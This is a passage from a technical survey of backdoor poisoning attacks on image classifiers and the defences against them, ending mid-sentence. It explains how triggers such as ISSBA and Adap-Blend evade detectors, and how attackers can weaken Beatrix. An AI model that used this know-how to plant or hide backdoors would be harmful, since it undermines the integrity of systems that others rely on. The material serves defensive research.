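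BadNets did not fit the pattern in BackdoorBench. The loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the finished network had a high ASR. Wu and colleagues suggest the patch is too small to survive data augmentation, the random changes trainers make to images to add variety. They did not repeat the test without augmentation or with a larger patch.

The poisoning rate can also determine whether a network learns a patch early. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) put a patch in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, trained a network for ten epochs and picked out the 5% of training images with the lowest loss. When 5% of the data was poisoned, this group contained 95% of the poisoned images. When 0.3% was poisoned, it contained only 2%. A random selection of the same size would have contained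 about 5% of them, so the network had not learned these images early. The attack still succeeded on 99% of test images.

Adap-Blend, the variant of Blended that uses a weaker trigger in training, gave a more extreme result. It also adds cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger no longer predicts the target label perfectly. At both poisoning rates, none of the poisoned images were among the 5% of images with the lowest loss. The ASR was still 82% with 5% of the data poisoned and 51% with 0.3%. Because Adap-Blend changes both the strength of the trigger and how well it predicts the label, it is unclear from this test which change delayed learning. But the result shows that a backdoor can work without being learned early, which matters for defences that look for poisoned images among those with the lowest loss.

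Training settings also affect how well a network learns the trigger. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measured how steeply the loss on poisoned samples falls as a model learns them. Some settings produced models that were accurate on clean data yet resistant to the backdoor.

### A shallow path learns the trigger first

Wu and colleagues conclude that a network learns the simple link between trigger and target label before the more complicated links between objects and their classes. Loss curves alone cannot establish that the network learns the trigger link first because it is simpler. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this idea by changing the network.

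In one experiment, a small 16-layer network had an added two-layer branch that ran from the input image straight to the final classifier. The prediction was the average of the two branches' probabilities, and both branches were trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Under all five attacks in this test, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the deep one in the first few epochs, so it had learned the trigger before it could recognise objects well.

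In a test with eight attacks, the researchers also compared the gradients reaching the two branches' class scores. At the start, the two gradients had almost the same length and direction, on both poisoned and clean images. By the sixth epoch, the shallow branch's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times as long as the deep branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as long for SIG. On clean images, the ratio stayed close to 1.

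These ratios overstate the natural advantage of a shallow path. When a network averages the probabilities from two branches, the gradient reaching each branch is proportional to the probability that branch already gives the label. A branch that gets slightly ahead on poisoned images therefore receives more of the next update. The researchers also gave the shallow branch an attention module, which learns to emphasise certain parts of the image, to help it find triggers. The experiment does not show how much of the lead came from having only two layers.

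The lead was also temporary. Without extra measures to keep the branches apart, the deep branch also learned the backdoor, and the ASR under the Blended attack was 98.46% after full training.

A network that has learned this shortcut still processes the rest of the picture. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* estimates the mutual information between an image and the network's last hidden layer, which measures how much the layer's values reveal about the image. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, the estimate was higher for poisoned images than for clean ones. The paper attributes this to the layer representing both the trigger and the original object. The estimates depend on random noise added inside the network, because without it the mutual information would hardly change during training.

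### What theory adds

Learning a trigger quickly does not necessarily produce a strong backdoor. Flynn and colleagues explained why attack success rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. They analysed a linear classifier trained on two classes, with a pattern of strength $s$ added to the poisoned samples. Under squared loss, the classifier's response to the trigger direction is approximately

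$$h(s) = \frac{As}{B + Cs^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The response is greatest at $s = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then shrinks. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned samples easy to fit with only a small weight on the trigger. For other common losses, the gradient from these samples fades once the classifier gets them right by a wide margin. If the attacker later uses a weaker trigger, that small weight is not enough. ResNet-18 networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same rise and fall, although the proof does not cover them.

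*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how much stronger a trigger must be when the attacker poisons fewer samples. It compares training that adjusts only how a model weighs fixed features with training that also changes the features. The required strength grows as $\gamma^{-1/2}$ when the features are fixed, where γ is the poisoning rate, but only as $\gamma^{-1/4}$ when they can change. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many samples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with fixed features but only about 3.2 times as strong with adaptable ones.

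The difference comes from a quadratic term that the model can use as a trigger detector:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

On clean data, training leaves β at zero. Poisoned samples make β negative, with a magnitude proportional to $\gamma s^2$ when the poisoning rate is low. The squared response to the trigger is also proportional to $s^2$, so the detector shifts the output in proportion to $\gamma s^4$, while the linear part alone shifts it in proportion to $\gamma s^2$.

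In this calculation, Seddik and Seddik chose the feature direction $u$ that best matched the trigger. When they let training find the direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They also trained the same neural network with and without adaptable features on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At every poisoning rate, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the version with adaptable features. This is direct evidence that learning new features makes a network easier to backdoor, but it isn't evidence about whether the network learns the trigger early.

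Both theories imply that a trigger is most effective in a direction in which clean images vary little, because the clean data then counteract it less. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their text, but in their formula the required strength increases with the variance in the trigger's direction.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) includes a proof that, for linear models with more weights than the task needs, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues could use a picture of random noise as a trigger, although their networks were not linear.

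### Shared and sample-specific triggers

If agreement between gradients drives learning, a trigger that changes from image to image should be harder to learn. The best evidence so far comes from Zhu, Li and colleagues, who found that single ISSBA patterns work better when reused as shared triggers, but they measured attack success, not gradients.

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger by the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measured sharpness with $\lambda_{max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Moving the weights a distance $d$ from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{max}d^2$. They found a $\lambda_{max}$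 of 176.2 for WaNet on clean images, so a step of 0.1 adds about 0.9 to the loss.

Wu and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss from 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, for networks with 10% of the training data poisoned. On clean images, the loss was fairly flat for most attacks. On poisoned images, it was even flatter for several shared triggers, including SIG, LF and TrojanNN, but could be very sharp for the sample-specific triggers of ISSBA, WaNet and the Input-aware attack. BadNets was again an exception, because its loss was sharp even though its trigger is shared. They think the BadNets patch may activate one path through the network so strongly that small changes to the weights have large effects.

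They suggest that flatness partly explains why shared triggers work reliably on new images. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the attacks differ in more than their triggers. In WaNet, Input-aware and TrojanNN, the attacker controls training, which can itself affect the curvature. Among the attacks named here that only poison data, only ISSBA has a sample-specific trigger, and its loss is sharp, like that of BadNets.

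### The effect of the network's architecture

Wu and colleagues also trained three kinds of network, PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny, on data poisoned by five attacks. Blended had a similar ASR on all three, and BadNets did especially well on VGG19-BN, an older 19-layer design. The three attacks with sample-specific triggers, ISSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the other two networks.

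To see where the networks respond to triggers, they defined a backdoor activation ratio. They ran an equal mix of clean and poisoned images through a network and found the $k$ images that activated each neuron most. A neuron's score is the share of those images that were poisoned, and a layer's ratio is the highest score among its neurons. A neuron unaffected by the trigger would score about 0.5 on average, so only a ratio well above that suggests that the layer has a neuron that detects the trigger.

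With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks with higher ratios across the layers also had higher ASRs. In VGG19-BN, the ratios varied widely between attacks and datasets and were sometimes very low even in the last layers. Unlike VGG19-BN, the other two networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections may amplify the response to the trigger as it passes through the network, but they call their analysis preliminary.

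The suggestion does not explain why BadNets did so well on VGG19-BN. The networks also differ in depth, width and other details, any of which could affect how they learn a faint pattern. ISSBA can also work without residual connections, since it succeeded on VGG-16, which, like VGG19-BN, has none. Zhu, Wang and colleagues mention an earlier defence that removes residual connections from a backdoored network and then fine-tunes it on clean images, but the fine-tuning could account for some of the defence's success. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same poisoned data with and without the connections.

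## Why detectors that expect one shared trigger miss ISSBA, and what catches it

A network that has learned a backdoor carries traces of it in its weights and in its responses to triggered images. By 2020, researchers had built several defences that search for these traces. Li and colleagues argued that most of them work only if every poisoned image contains the same trigger, and they designed ISSBA to break that assumption. They tested six defences on networks trained with 10% of the data poisoned. For comparison, they ran the same tests on BadNets and the Blended attack, which both used the same small square in the bottom right corner as the trigger.

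### Neural Cleanse searches for one small pattern

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making an ordinary network label every dog, car and horse "aeroplane" takes large changes to the images, while in a backdoored network a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The defender needs the trained network and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data.

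The defence takes each label $t$ in turn and treats it as a possible target. It searches for a pattern Δ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$x'_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

The search minimises the loss for label $t$ on the altered images, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. It therefore settles on roughly the smallest pattern that sends images of all the other classes to $t$. After repeating this for every label, the defender compares the mask sizes $s_t$ using an anomaly index:

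$$\text{index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(s)}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Suppose the median size is 64, the denominator is 13, and one label's mask size is 16. That label's index is (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7. Because its mask is unusually small, the label is probably the attacker's target.

The search produced patterns similar to the white square in the corner for BadNets and Blended. For ISSBA, it produced patterns that Li and colleagues call meaningless. ISSBA had the lowest anomaly index of the three attacks with ResNet-18, and with VGG-16 on ImageNet, but the highest with VGG-16 on faces.

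Li and colleagues argue that ISSBA resisted the defence even there, because Neural Cleanse has to recover something close to the real trigger as well as raise an alarm. That requirement is reasonable if the defender wants to filter out triggered images, but the alarm is enough for deciding whether to use the network. A recovered pattern can also look meaningless and still change the label, since the search selects patterns for that effect.

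The high index on faces fits the earlier swap test, in which a trigger made for one face nearly always worked on another. If a single pattern works on nearly every face, a search for a shared trigger can find it. However, the swap test used ResNet-18, so this is only a possible explanation.

### A small square is easy to find

The Blended attack in these tests was easy to detect for reasons unrelated to its shared trigger. Neural Cleanse uses the blending formula with a separate blend ratio for each pixel, so the size of the mask that reproduces each trigger is simple to calculate. An opaque 20×20-pixel square needs mask values that sum to 400, or only 40 at 10% opacity. A picture blended over a whole 224×224-pixel image at α = 0.2 needs a sum of about 10,000.

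A search for unusually small masks therefore suits the small Blended square even better than the BadNets square, but it suits the original Blended attack badly. The search might still find a smaller pattern that could replace the full picture, but Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that earlier studies found trigger-recovery methods ineffective against large triggers.

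Unlike the small square, ISSBA's trigger varies between images and covers the whole image, so the comparison cannot show which difference made Neural Cleanse fail. Testing Neural Cleanse on a full-size Blended trigger, which also covers the whole image but is the same in every image, would have helped to separate the two.

### STRIP and SentiNet try the trigger on other images

STRIP checks one image at a time, usually while the network is in use. The defender overlays the suspicious image with a series of clean ones and records the network's prediction for each mixture. An ordinary photograph of a dog gives varied answers, because each overlay adds a different object. If the image contains a strong trigger, the answer stays the same whatever the defender overlays. As Li and colleagues describe the score, it is the entropy of the average prediction:

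$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \log_2 \bar{p}_k$$

Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over all the mixtures. Low entropy marks an image as suspicious. The entropy is 0 if every mixture gets the label "aeroplane" with full confidence, and 3.3 bits if the predictions spread evenly over ten classes.

Under STRIP, ISSBA's images had higher entropy than those of BadNets and Blended on both ImageNet and faces. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sample-specific trigger. That explanation is doubtful for faces, where ISSBA's triggers usually worked on other images too. An overlay can also interfere with a trigger simply by adding fine detail that masks a faint pattern. If that explains the higher entropy, a faint shared trigger should sometimes escape STRIP as well.

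SentiNet first uses Grad-CAM to produce a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. The defender cuts out the hottest region, pastes it onto clean images and counts how many change to the same label. A dog's ear pasted onto a car should seldom change the label, but a patch trigger usually will. SentiNet assumes that the trigger sits in one compact region and works on other images.

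Li and colleagues compared only the heat maps. The maps highlighted the square trigger used in BadNets and Blended. They also highlighted the triggers of two other attacks that the researchers had adapted for the test, one using a movable block and the other a shared pattern computed to mislead the network. For ISSBA, the maps missed the trigger and differed considerably from image to image. The original Blended trigger would probably be hard to locate this way too, because it is a picture spread over the whole image, with no compact region to cut out.

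Li and colleagues also tested DF-TND, a defence that computes one misleading pattern for many images and measures how much each class's score rises. If one class's score rose far more than the others, that would reveal the target. They tried nine settings and kept those most favourable to the defence, but the target class's score did not rise the most on either dataset.

### Fine-Pruning and Spectral Signatures look inside the network

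Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by how strongly they respond, and removes the least active ones first. Neurons that respond only to the trigger should be inactive on clean images, so pruning should remove them early. The full method then fine-tunes the network on clean data. Li and colleagues report how the ASR changed with the share of neurons pruned from the last convolutional layer.

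Pruning 20% of the neurons from ResNet-18 brought Blended's ASR below 10% on both datasets and sharply reduced BadNets' ASR, but ISSBA's stayed above 95%. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, bringing Blended's ASR below 10% took 60% pruning, and ISSBA's was still above 95%.

Li and colleagues suggest that a network can detect a simple shared pattern with only a few dedicated neurons, whereas a varying pattern involves neurons that clean images also activate. The results fit this explanation, but the trigger's appearance could also explain them. Fine texture is more common in ordinary photographs than a faint white square with a cross through it, so neurons that respond to ISSBA's noise-like pattern may always be active, even on clean images.

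Spectral Signatures examines the training data, one label at a time. The defender records the network's internal features, $h(x)$, for every image with that label and subtracts their average, $\bar{h}$. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then gives the direction $u$ along which the features vary most. Each image's outlier score is its squared distance from the average in that direction:

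$$\tau(x) = \big((h(x)-\bar{h})\cdot u\big)^2$$

If a minority of the images carry a trigger, they should lie far from the average in this direction and score highest. The defender then removes the highest-scoring images.

Li and colleagues scored 50 clean and 50 poisoned images, and the clean ones scored unexpectedly high. The poisoning rate alone could explain this, even if the varying trigger had no effect. At a 10% poisoning rate, ISSBA's target class on ImageNet contained about 20 poisoned images for every clean one, so clean images were rare in that class. The 100 scored images, however, were evenly split.

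A later comparison supports this reading. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, including Blended with a full-size Hello Kitty image at α = 0.2. When 10% of the data was poisoned, poisoned images made up half of the target class. The defence found only 39% of BadNets images, 44% of Blended images and 44% of ISSBA images, and wrongly flagged about 51% of the clean ones. With 5% poisoned, it found 98%, 89% and 88%, but still flagged nearly half of the clean images. It detected ISSBA about as often as Blended at both rates, so the varying trigger gave ISSBA no visible advantage against this defence.

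### Beatrix compares pairs of features

Varying triggers defeat the earlier detectors, so Ma and colleagues looked for a sign of the attack that does not depend on a shared pattern. Their detector, Beatrix, uses the fact that when a backdoored network labels a dog image containing a trigger "aeroplane", its intermediate layers still respond differently than they do to real aeroplanes. This difference can occur even when each image carries a different trigger.

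A convolutional layer contains many channels, each of which measures how strongly one kind of feature appears at each position in the image. Earlier detectors often compared the average responses of clean and poisoned images. Beatrix also compares how the channels vary together. Suppose a real aeroplane activates two channels at the same two of four positions, so both have responses (1, 1, 0, 0). A triggered dog activates them at different positions, so their responses are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each channel has the same average in both images, but multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives 2 for the aeroplane and 0 for the dog.

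A Gram matrix contains this sum for every pair of channels. If $v$ is the table of responses, with one row per channel and one column per position, the matrix is $G = vv^\top$. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions:

$$G^{p} = \left(v^{p}\,(v^{p})^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

Raising the responses to the power $p$ gives more weight to the strongest ones. Ma and colleagues found that detection stopped improving at about the fourth order, so they used orders 1 to 4 in most of their tests.

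They also give a short mathematical argument for the method. For a feature vector $z$ with mean μ and covariance Σ, the expected Gram matrix is

$$E(zz^\top) = \mu\mu^\top + \Sigma$$

Clean and poisoned images can therefore have the same mean features and still have different Gram matrices, as long as their covariances differ.

To check an image, the defender computes the Gram matrices of a few clean images from the class that the network predicted. For each matrix entry, the defender finds the median and the MAD across these clean images and sets a normal range of 10 MADs on either side of the median. If an entry of the checked image falls outside its range, it scores its distance from the nearest limit divided by that limit; otherwise it scores zero. The image's deviation score is the average over all entries. The defender can set the alarm level so that, for example, 95% of clean images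 score below it.

Beatrix can also identify the target class from a collection of images. It uses the deviation scores to split each class's images into two groups, then applies a statistical test, regularised maximum mean discrepancy, to measure how much the groups' features differ. The test does not assume that the features follow a bell curve. The defender converts the results into an anomaly index like Neural Cleanse's and flags any class scoring about 7.4 or more.

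### Beatrix's results on ISSBA

Ma and colleagues trained 20 networks on ImageNet images, giving each network an ISSBA backdoor with a different target class. They tested whether several defences could identify the target classes and, separately, whether the defences could pick out the triggered images in a set of 2,000, half of which were clean. In the table, recall is the share of target classes or triggered images that the defence found, precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

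| Task | Defence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target class | Neural Cleanse | 15.9% | 35.0% | 21.9% |
| | Activation Clustering | 35.3% | 90.0% | 50.7% |
| | SCAn | 72.7% | 40.0% | 51.6% |
| | Beatrix | 100% | 85.0% | 91.9% |
| Find triggered images | STRIP | 41.9% | 17.5% | 24.6% |
| | SentiNet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | SCAn | 79.2% | 45.8% | 58.0% |
| | Beatrix | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

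Activation Clustering splits each class's features into two clusters and checks how well separated they are. SCAn assumes that clean and poisoned features form two bell-shaped groups with different centres but the same spread.

Beatrix's percentages correspond to detecting 17 of the 20 target classes with no false alarms and, for individual images, 985 of the 1,000 triggered images with about 10 false alarms. STRIP did worse than guessing, since it caught 17.5% of the triggered images but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 24% of the clean ones.

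Despite its low F1 score, Activation Clustering found 18 of the 20 target classes, one more than Beatrix. It also raised about 33 false alarms, or one or two per network. If Ma and colleagues checked every class of every network, it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean classes. Even this simple clustering method, published before ISSBA, could usually separate the attack's poisoned images from clean ones.

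Beatrix needs access to the network's internal features and some clean images of each class. Ma and colleagues normally used 30 per class. In tests on the Input-aware attack, 8 per class were enough to identify the target class, and Beatrix still worked when up to 5 of the 30 were poisoned. That tolerance is useful because a defender who selects clean images by eye could easily include some with an invisible trigger.

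An attacker who knows about Beatrix and controls training can weaken it. Ma and colleagues added a loss to the Input-aware attack that pushes the Gram matrices of poisoned images towards those of real target images. They conclude that the attacker can defeat Beatrix only by ruining the network. At the strongest useful setting on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 14% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but clean accuracy was only 69.5%. A milder setting worked better for the attacker, with clean accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary Input-aware attack, and an ASR of 94.6%. Beatrix caught 51.7% of triggered images at that setting. An ISSBA attacker can't add this loss, because the victim does the training.

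### Switching off neurons to see which predictions hold

Prediction shift backdoor detection (PSBD) looks for poisoned images in the training data using dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's neurons. Li, Chen and colleagues noticed that under dropout, a backdoored network often changes its prediction for a clean image, in many cases to the attacker's target label, while its predictions for triggered images are more stable. They suggest that the network learns the trigger so thoroughly that it still responds strongly enough to keep its prediction when many neurons are switched off.

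The defender first trains a network on the suspicious data, then records its confidence in its predicted class $c$ for each image, with and without dropout. The score is the average loss of confidence over $k$ runs with dropout:

$$\text{PSU}(x) = P_c(x;\theta) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c(x;\theta'_i)$$

Here θ is the complete network and $\theta'_i$ is the network in the $i$-th run with dropout. A low score means the prediction barely changed, which is suspicious. The defender needs some clean images, but not their labels, to choose the dropout rate and the threshold. The dropout rate should change about 80% of the predictions for these clean images, while keeping the predictions for the training set, which may contain triggered images, as stable as possible by comparison. The threshold is set so that a quarter of the clean images score below it.

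The table compares PSBD with STRIP on data that was 10% poisoned. The first number in each cell is the share of poisoned images found, and the number in brackets is the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| | STRIP, Blended | STRIP, ISSBA | PSBD, Blended | PSBD, ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% (11.8%) | 77.4% (12.0%) | 100% (13.5%) | 100% (11.3%) |
| German traffic signs | 89.7% (9.3%) | 72.5% (9.2%) | 91.0% (20.7%) | 99.9% (21.1%) |
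| Tiny ImageNet | 24.9% (8.6%) | 95.4% (9.7%) | 91.9% (10.8%) | 88.6% (20.9%) |

PSBD found most of the poisoned images from both attacks on all three datasets, but it also flagged many clean images. On CIFAR-10 with ISSBA, it would discard about 5,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. With 5% of the data poisoned, it still found at least 89% of ISSBA images and 86% of Blended images.

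STRIP caught about three quarters of ISSBA's images on two datasets and nearly all of them on Tiny ImageNet, where it missed three quarters of the Blended images. These results contradict the simple account that STRIP catches shared triggers and misses sample-specific ones. STRIP can catch a shared trigger only if the trigger stays recognisable under the overlay, and a faint full-size picture may not.

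It is less clear why STRIP did so much better on ISSBA here than in Ma and colleagues' test. Li, Chen and colleagues took ready-made poisoned images from BackdoorBench, worked with smaller photographs, and used the same images for training and detection. Their ISSBA network for Tiny ImageNet was also only 45.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 61.5% for an unpoisoned network. Any of these differences could have made the trigger dominate the prediction.

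SCAn's results were also surprising. On CIFAR-10 it found 96.3% of ISSBA's poisoned images and wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the clean ones, although it had missed more than half of the triggered images in Ma and colleagues' test. It did not finish within the time limit on the other two datasets. These reversals suggest that a detector's score against ISSBA depends as much on the dataset and the version of the attack as on the detector.

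Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge having little theory to explain why PSBD works. They tested it against attackers who knew about the defence, but only with BadNets and WaNet, the image-bending attack. PSBD found at least 96.7% of the poisoned images in those tests.

### Ignoring a class's normal features

Some newer detectors search a trained network for a backdoor without assuming a particular kind of trigger. For each class, MM-BD searches for an input that maximises the margin, which is the class's score minus the next highest score. Backdoor training tends to give the target class an unusually large maximum margin. But some non-target classes also have large margins because their normal features are distinctive, and this can hide the target class or cause a false alarm.

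In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (December 2025), Yang, Miller and Kesidis proposed removing the contribution of those normal features. Their argument is clearest for a linear classifier, which scores an input $y$ for class $k$ as $w_k^\top y$. They assume that a non-target class's weights are a weighted sum of its clean training images. If the search is limited to inputs orthogonal to all those images, the highest possible score for that class is zero. The target class's weights also include a contribution from poisoned images, part of which is orthogonal to the clean images and remains, so only the target class can still score above zero.

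Real networks aren't linear, so the method uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. From about ten clean images per class, the defender learns which internal features the network needs to recognise the class. The method then penalises the search for a large margin when it produces features that resemble these. Defenders can add the same penalty to Neural Cleanse and other detectors.

Yang and colleagues did not test ISSBA, and the "blend" attack in their experiments is a 3-by-3-pixel patch at α = 0.2. The nearest comparison for ISSBA is the Input-aware attack. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 trials in which each detector was correct, which for a backdoored network includes identifying the target class. They poisoned 5% of the data for both attacks.

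| Detector | Clean networks | Small blended patch | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| Neural Cleanse with the penalty | 70% | 100% | 74% |
| MM-BD | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| MM-BD with the penalty | 96% | 100% | 84% |

At 10% poisoning, MM-BD with the penalty identified the Input-aware attack in 96% of trials. On other data, at 5% poisoning, it identified the same attack in only 36% of trials on traffic signs and 28% on Tiny ImageNet. Each percentage comes from ten networks, tested five times each, so small differences mean little.

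MM-BD with the penalty was also tested against two attacks that use blending. It was correct in 98% of trials against Adap-Blend, which uses only parts of the trigger picture in each training image. Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat their own method. They chose "dog" as the target class and blended a different random crop of a dog's face into each poisoned image, so that the trigger would share the target's normal features. Detection stayed at 100% for blend ratios up to 0.5 and fell only to 90% at 0.8, where the dog's features were plainly visible.

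### How far a sample-specific trigger protects an attack

The Input-aware attack tests Li and colleagues' argument better than ISSBA does, because its triggers seldom work on other images. Ma and colleagues compared it with shared-trigger attacks on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse's F1 score for finding the target class fell from 75.4% with shared triggers to 12.4% with Input-aware ones, and STRIP's score for finding triggered images fell from 91.9% to 29.7%. Beatrix's scores changed much less, from 96.8% to 91.1% for finding the target class and from 98.1% to 99.8% for finding triggered images. Image-specific triggers therefore give real protection against defences that try to reuse a trigger on other images, but little against one that, like Beatrix, checks whether the network's features match its prediction.

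Attackers can also escape the older detectors without varying the trigger in this way. Adap-Blend uses a single shared picture and correctly labelled cover samples. On CIFAR-10, STRIP found 1.4% of its poisoned images and SCAn found none, while PSBD found 98.2%. Yang and colleagues got a similar effect with an ordinary BadNets patch in an attack that makes the model label one class as another. Adding correctly labelled images with the patch cut the detection rate of MM-BD with the penalty from 96% to 70% when those images equalled 0.1% of the training data, and to 46% when they equalled 0.3%.

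Li and colleagues were right that many early defences depended on a shared trigger, but wrong to treat this as the main reason backdoors are detectable. Some of ISSBA's resistance came from using a faint trigger that covers the whole image, as a full-size Blended trigger also does. Varying the pattern mainly helps ISSBA evade methods that search for one reusable trigger, and even against those it is unreliable, as STRIP's results on Tiny ImageNet show.

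## Filtering poisoned data and repairing the trained model

After detecting a backdoor, a defender still has to remove it. A defender who has the training data can remove the poisoned images and retrain, or change the training so that the network never learns the trigger. With only the finished network and some clean images, the defender has to repair the network itself, which often reduces accuracy more.

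### Anti-backdoor learning and where it breaks

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* introduced ABL, a defence based on the early fall in loss on poisoned images. To run ABL in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) first trained a network on all the data for 20 epochs and set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. They continued training on the other 99%, then spent five epochs unlearning the images they had set aside, which means changing the weights to raise the loss on them.

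The first stage uses a modified loss, where $L$ is the usual loss on an image and $t$ is a threshold:

$$L_{ABL} = \text{sign}(L - t)\,L$$

Training lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above the threshold $t$, but below $t$ the sign flips and training raises the loss again. The losses of most clean images should therefore stay near $t$, while those of images with an easily learned trigger fall below it.

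If an attacker poisons 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, 2,500 images carry the trigger, but Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates only 500 images. At least 2,000 poisoned images stay in the data, so the network keeps learning the backdoor until the last stage. ABL works only if unlearning a few hundred examples also breaks the link between the trigger and the target label for other images. If the isolated images are mostly clean, the last stage lowers accuracy on clean images and leaves the backdoor in place.

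That can happen at low poisoning rates, where Guo, Pintor and colleagues found hardly any of the poisoned images among those with the lowest loss. Zhao and Wressnegger found that a lower poisoning rate narrows the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images in the first epochs. A slowly learned trigger, such as Adap-Blend's, causes the same problem at higher rates.

The right threshold also depends on the attack. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a threshold that is too low fails to suppress the backdoor, and one that is too high stops the network from learning clean images. The paper tried six thresholds for each attack and kept the best result. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL cut the Blended attack's ASR to 6.59%. Zhao and Wressnegger used one fixed threshold and a 5% poisoning rate. Their ASR averaged 34.98% over five runs with a standard deviation of 38 points, so the defence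 evidently worked in some runs and failed in others. Using a fixed threshold is closer to practice, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR to pick the best threshold.

ABL is also expensive when there is nothing to defend against. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 83.4%.

### HARVEY learns the backdoor in order to remove it

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (February 2025) presents HARVEY, a defence that trains a network to learn the backdoor and little else, then uses that network to find the poisoned images. The reasoning is that a backdoor is easier to learn than the real task, so a network specialised in the backdoor should separate poisoned images from clean ones more reliably than one still learning the real task.

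HARVEY sorts images by reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the image's label, and it has no upper limit. The reverse version swaps the roles of label and prediction, and works out as

$$L_{RCE} = C\,(1 - p_y)$$

where $C$ is a constant. This loss always lies between 0 and $C$, so it has a natural midpoint, at which the network gives the label a probability of one half. HARVEY can split the data there without adjusting a threshold for each attack.

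First, the defense trains an ordinary network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and marks the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspect. If 10% of the dataset is poisoned and all the poisoned images are in that half, 20% of the suspect images are poisoned.

HARVEY then discards this network and trains a new one, the reference network, for 20 rounds. In each round, the reference network trains on the suspects for ten epochs and spends one epoch unlearning the images currently considered clean. HARVEY then measures the network's loss on every training image and splits the data again at the midpoint. In the next round, the network trains on the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss, plus a few images from any class that would otherwise disappear.

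By the last round, the reference network is so biased toward the target label that most of the target's clean images are suspects too. In the toy example, the suspects would include real aeroplanes as well as triggered dogs. The reference network from the first round could still separate the two, so HARVEY uses it to sort the suspects again and returns the images it classifies as clean. A final network then trains from scratch on all the images that passed.

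With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned using the Hello Kitty trigger at α = 0.1, this procedure found all 5,000 poisoned images but also discarded about 2,200 clean ones. The ASR fell from 100% to 0.58%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.01% to 93.37%. Without the unlearning step, the split was less precise and clean accuracy dropped to 88.12%. The process took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

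An attacker who knows about HARVEY could plant something else that is easy to learn. In a test of this, copies of one clean picture filled part of the data set. The Blended attack's ASR stayed below 1%, but clean accuracy fell to about 90% or 91%, partly because the copies had replaced useful images.

### Keeping only the images that are hard to learn

HARVEY is designed to separate all poisoned images from clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger, who also developed HARVEY, dropped that goal in their 2026 method, which selects a coreset, a smaller set of images that can train a network nearly as well as the full set. Poisoned images are usually easy to learn, and so are many clean ones. Discarding both does little harm because the network can still learn the easy cases from the remaining images.

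The method measures how uncertain the network is about an image by the entropy of its prediction, $H$, which is low when the network is confident. A single measurement late in training is unreliable, because by then the network is confident about clean images as well. In tests with Blended, coresets chosen this way sometimes contained almost no poisoned images but more often contained many. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore average the entropy over $T$ epochs, after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 in each epoch:

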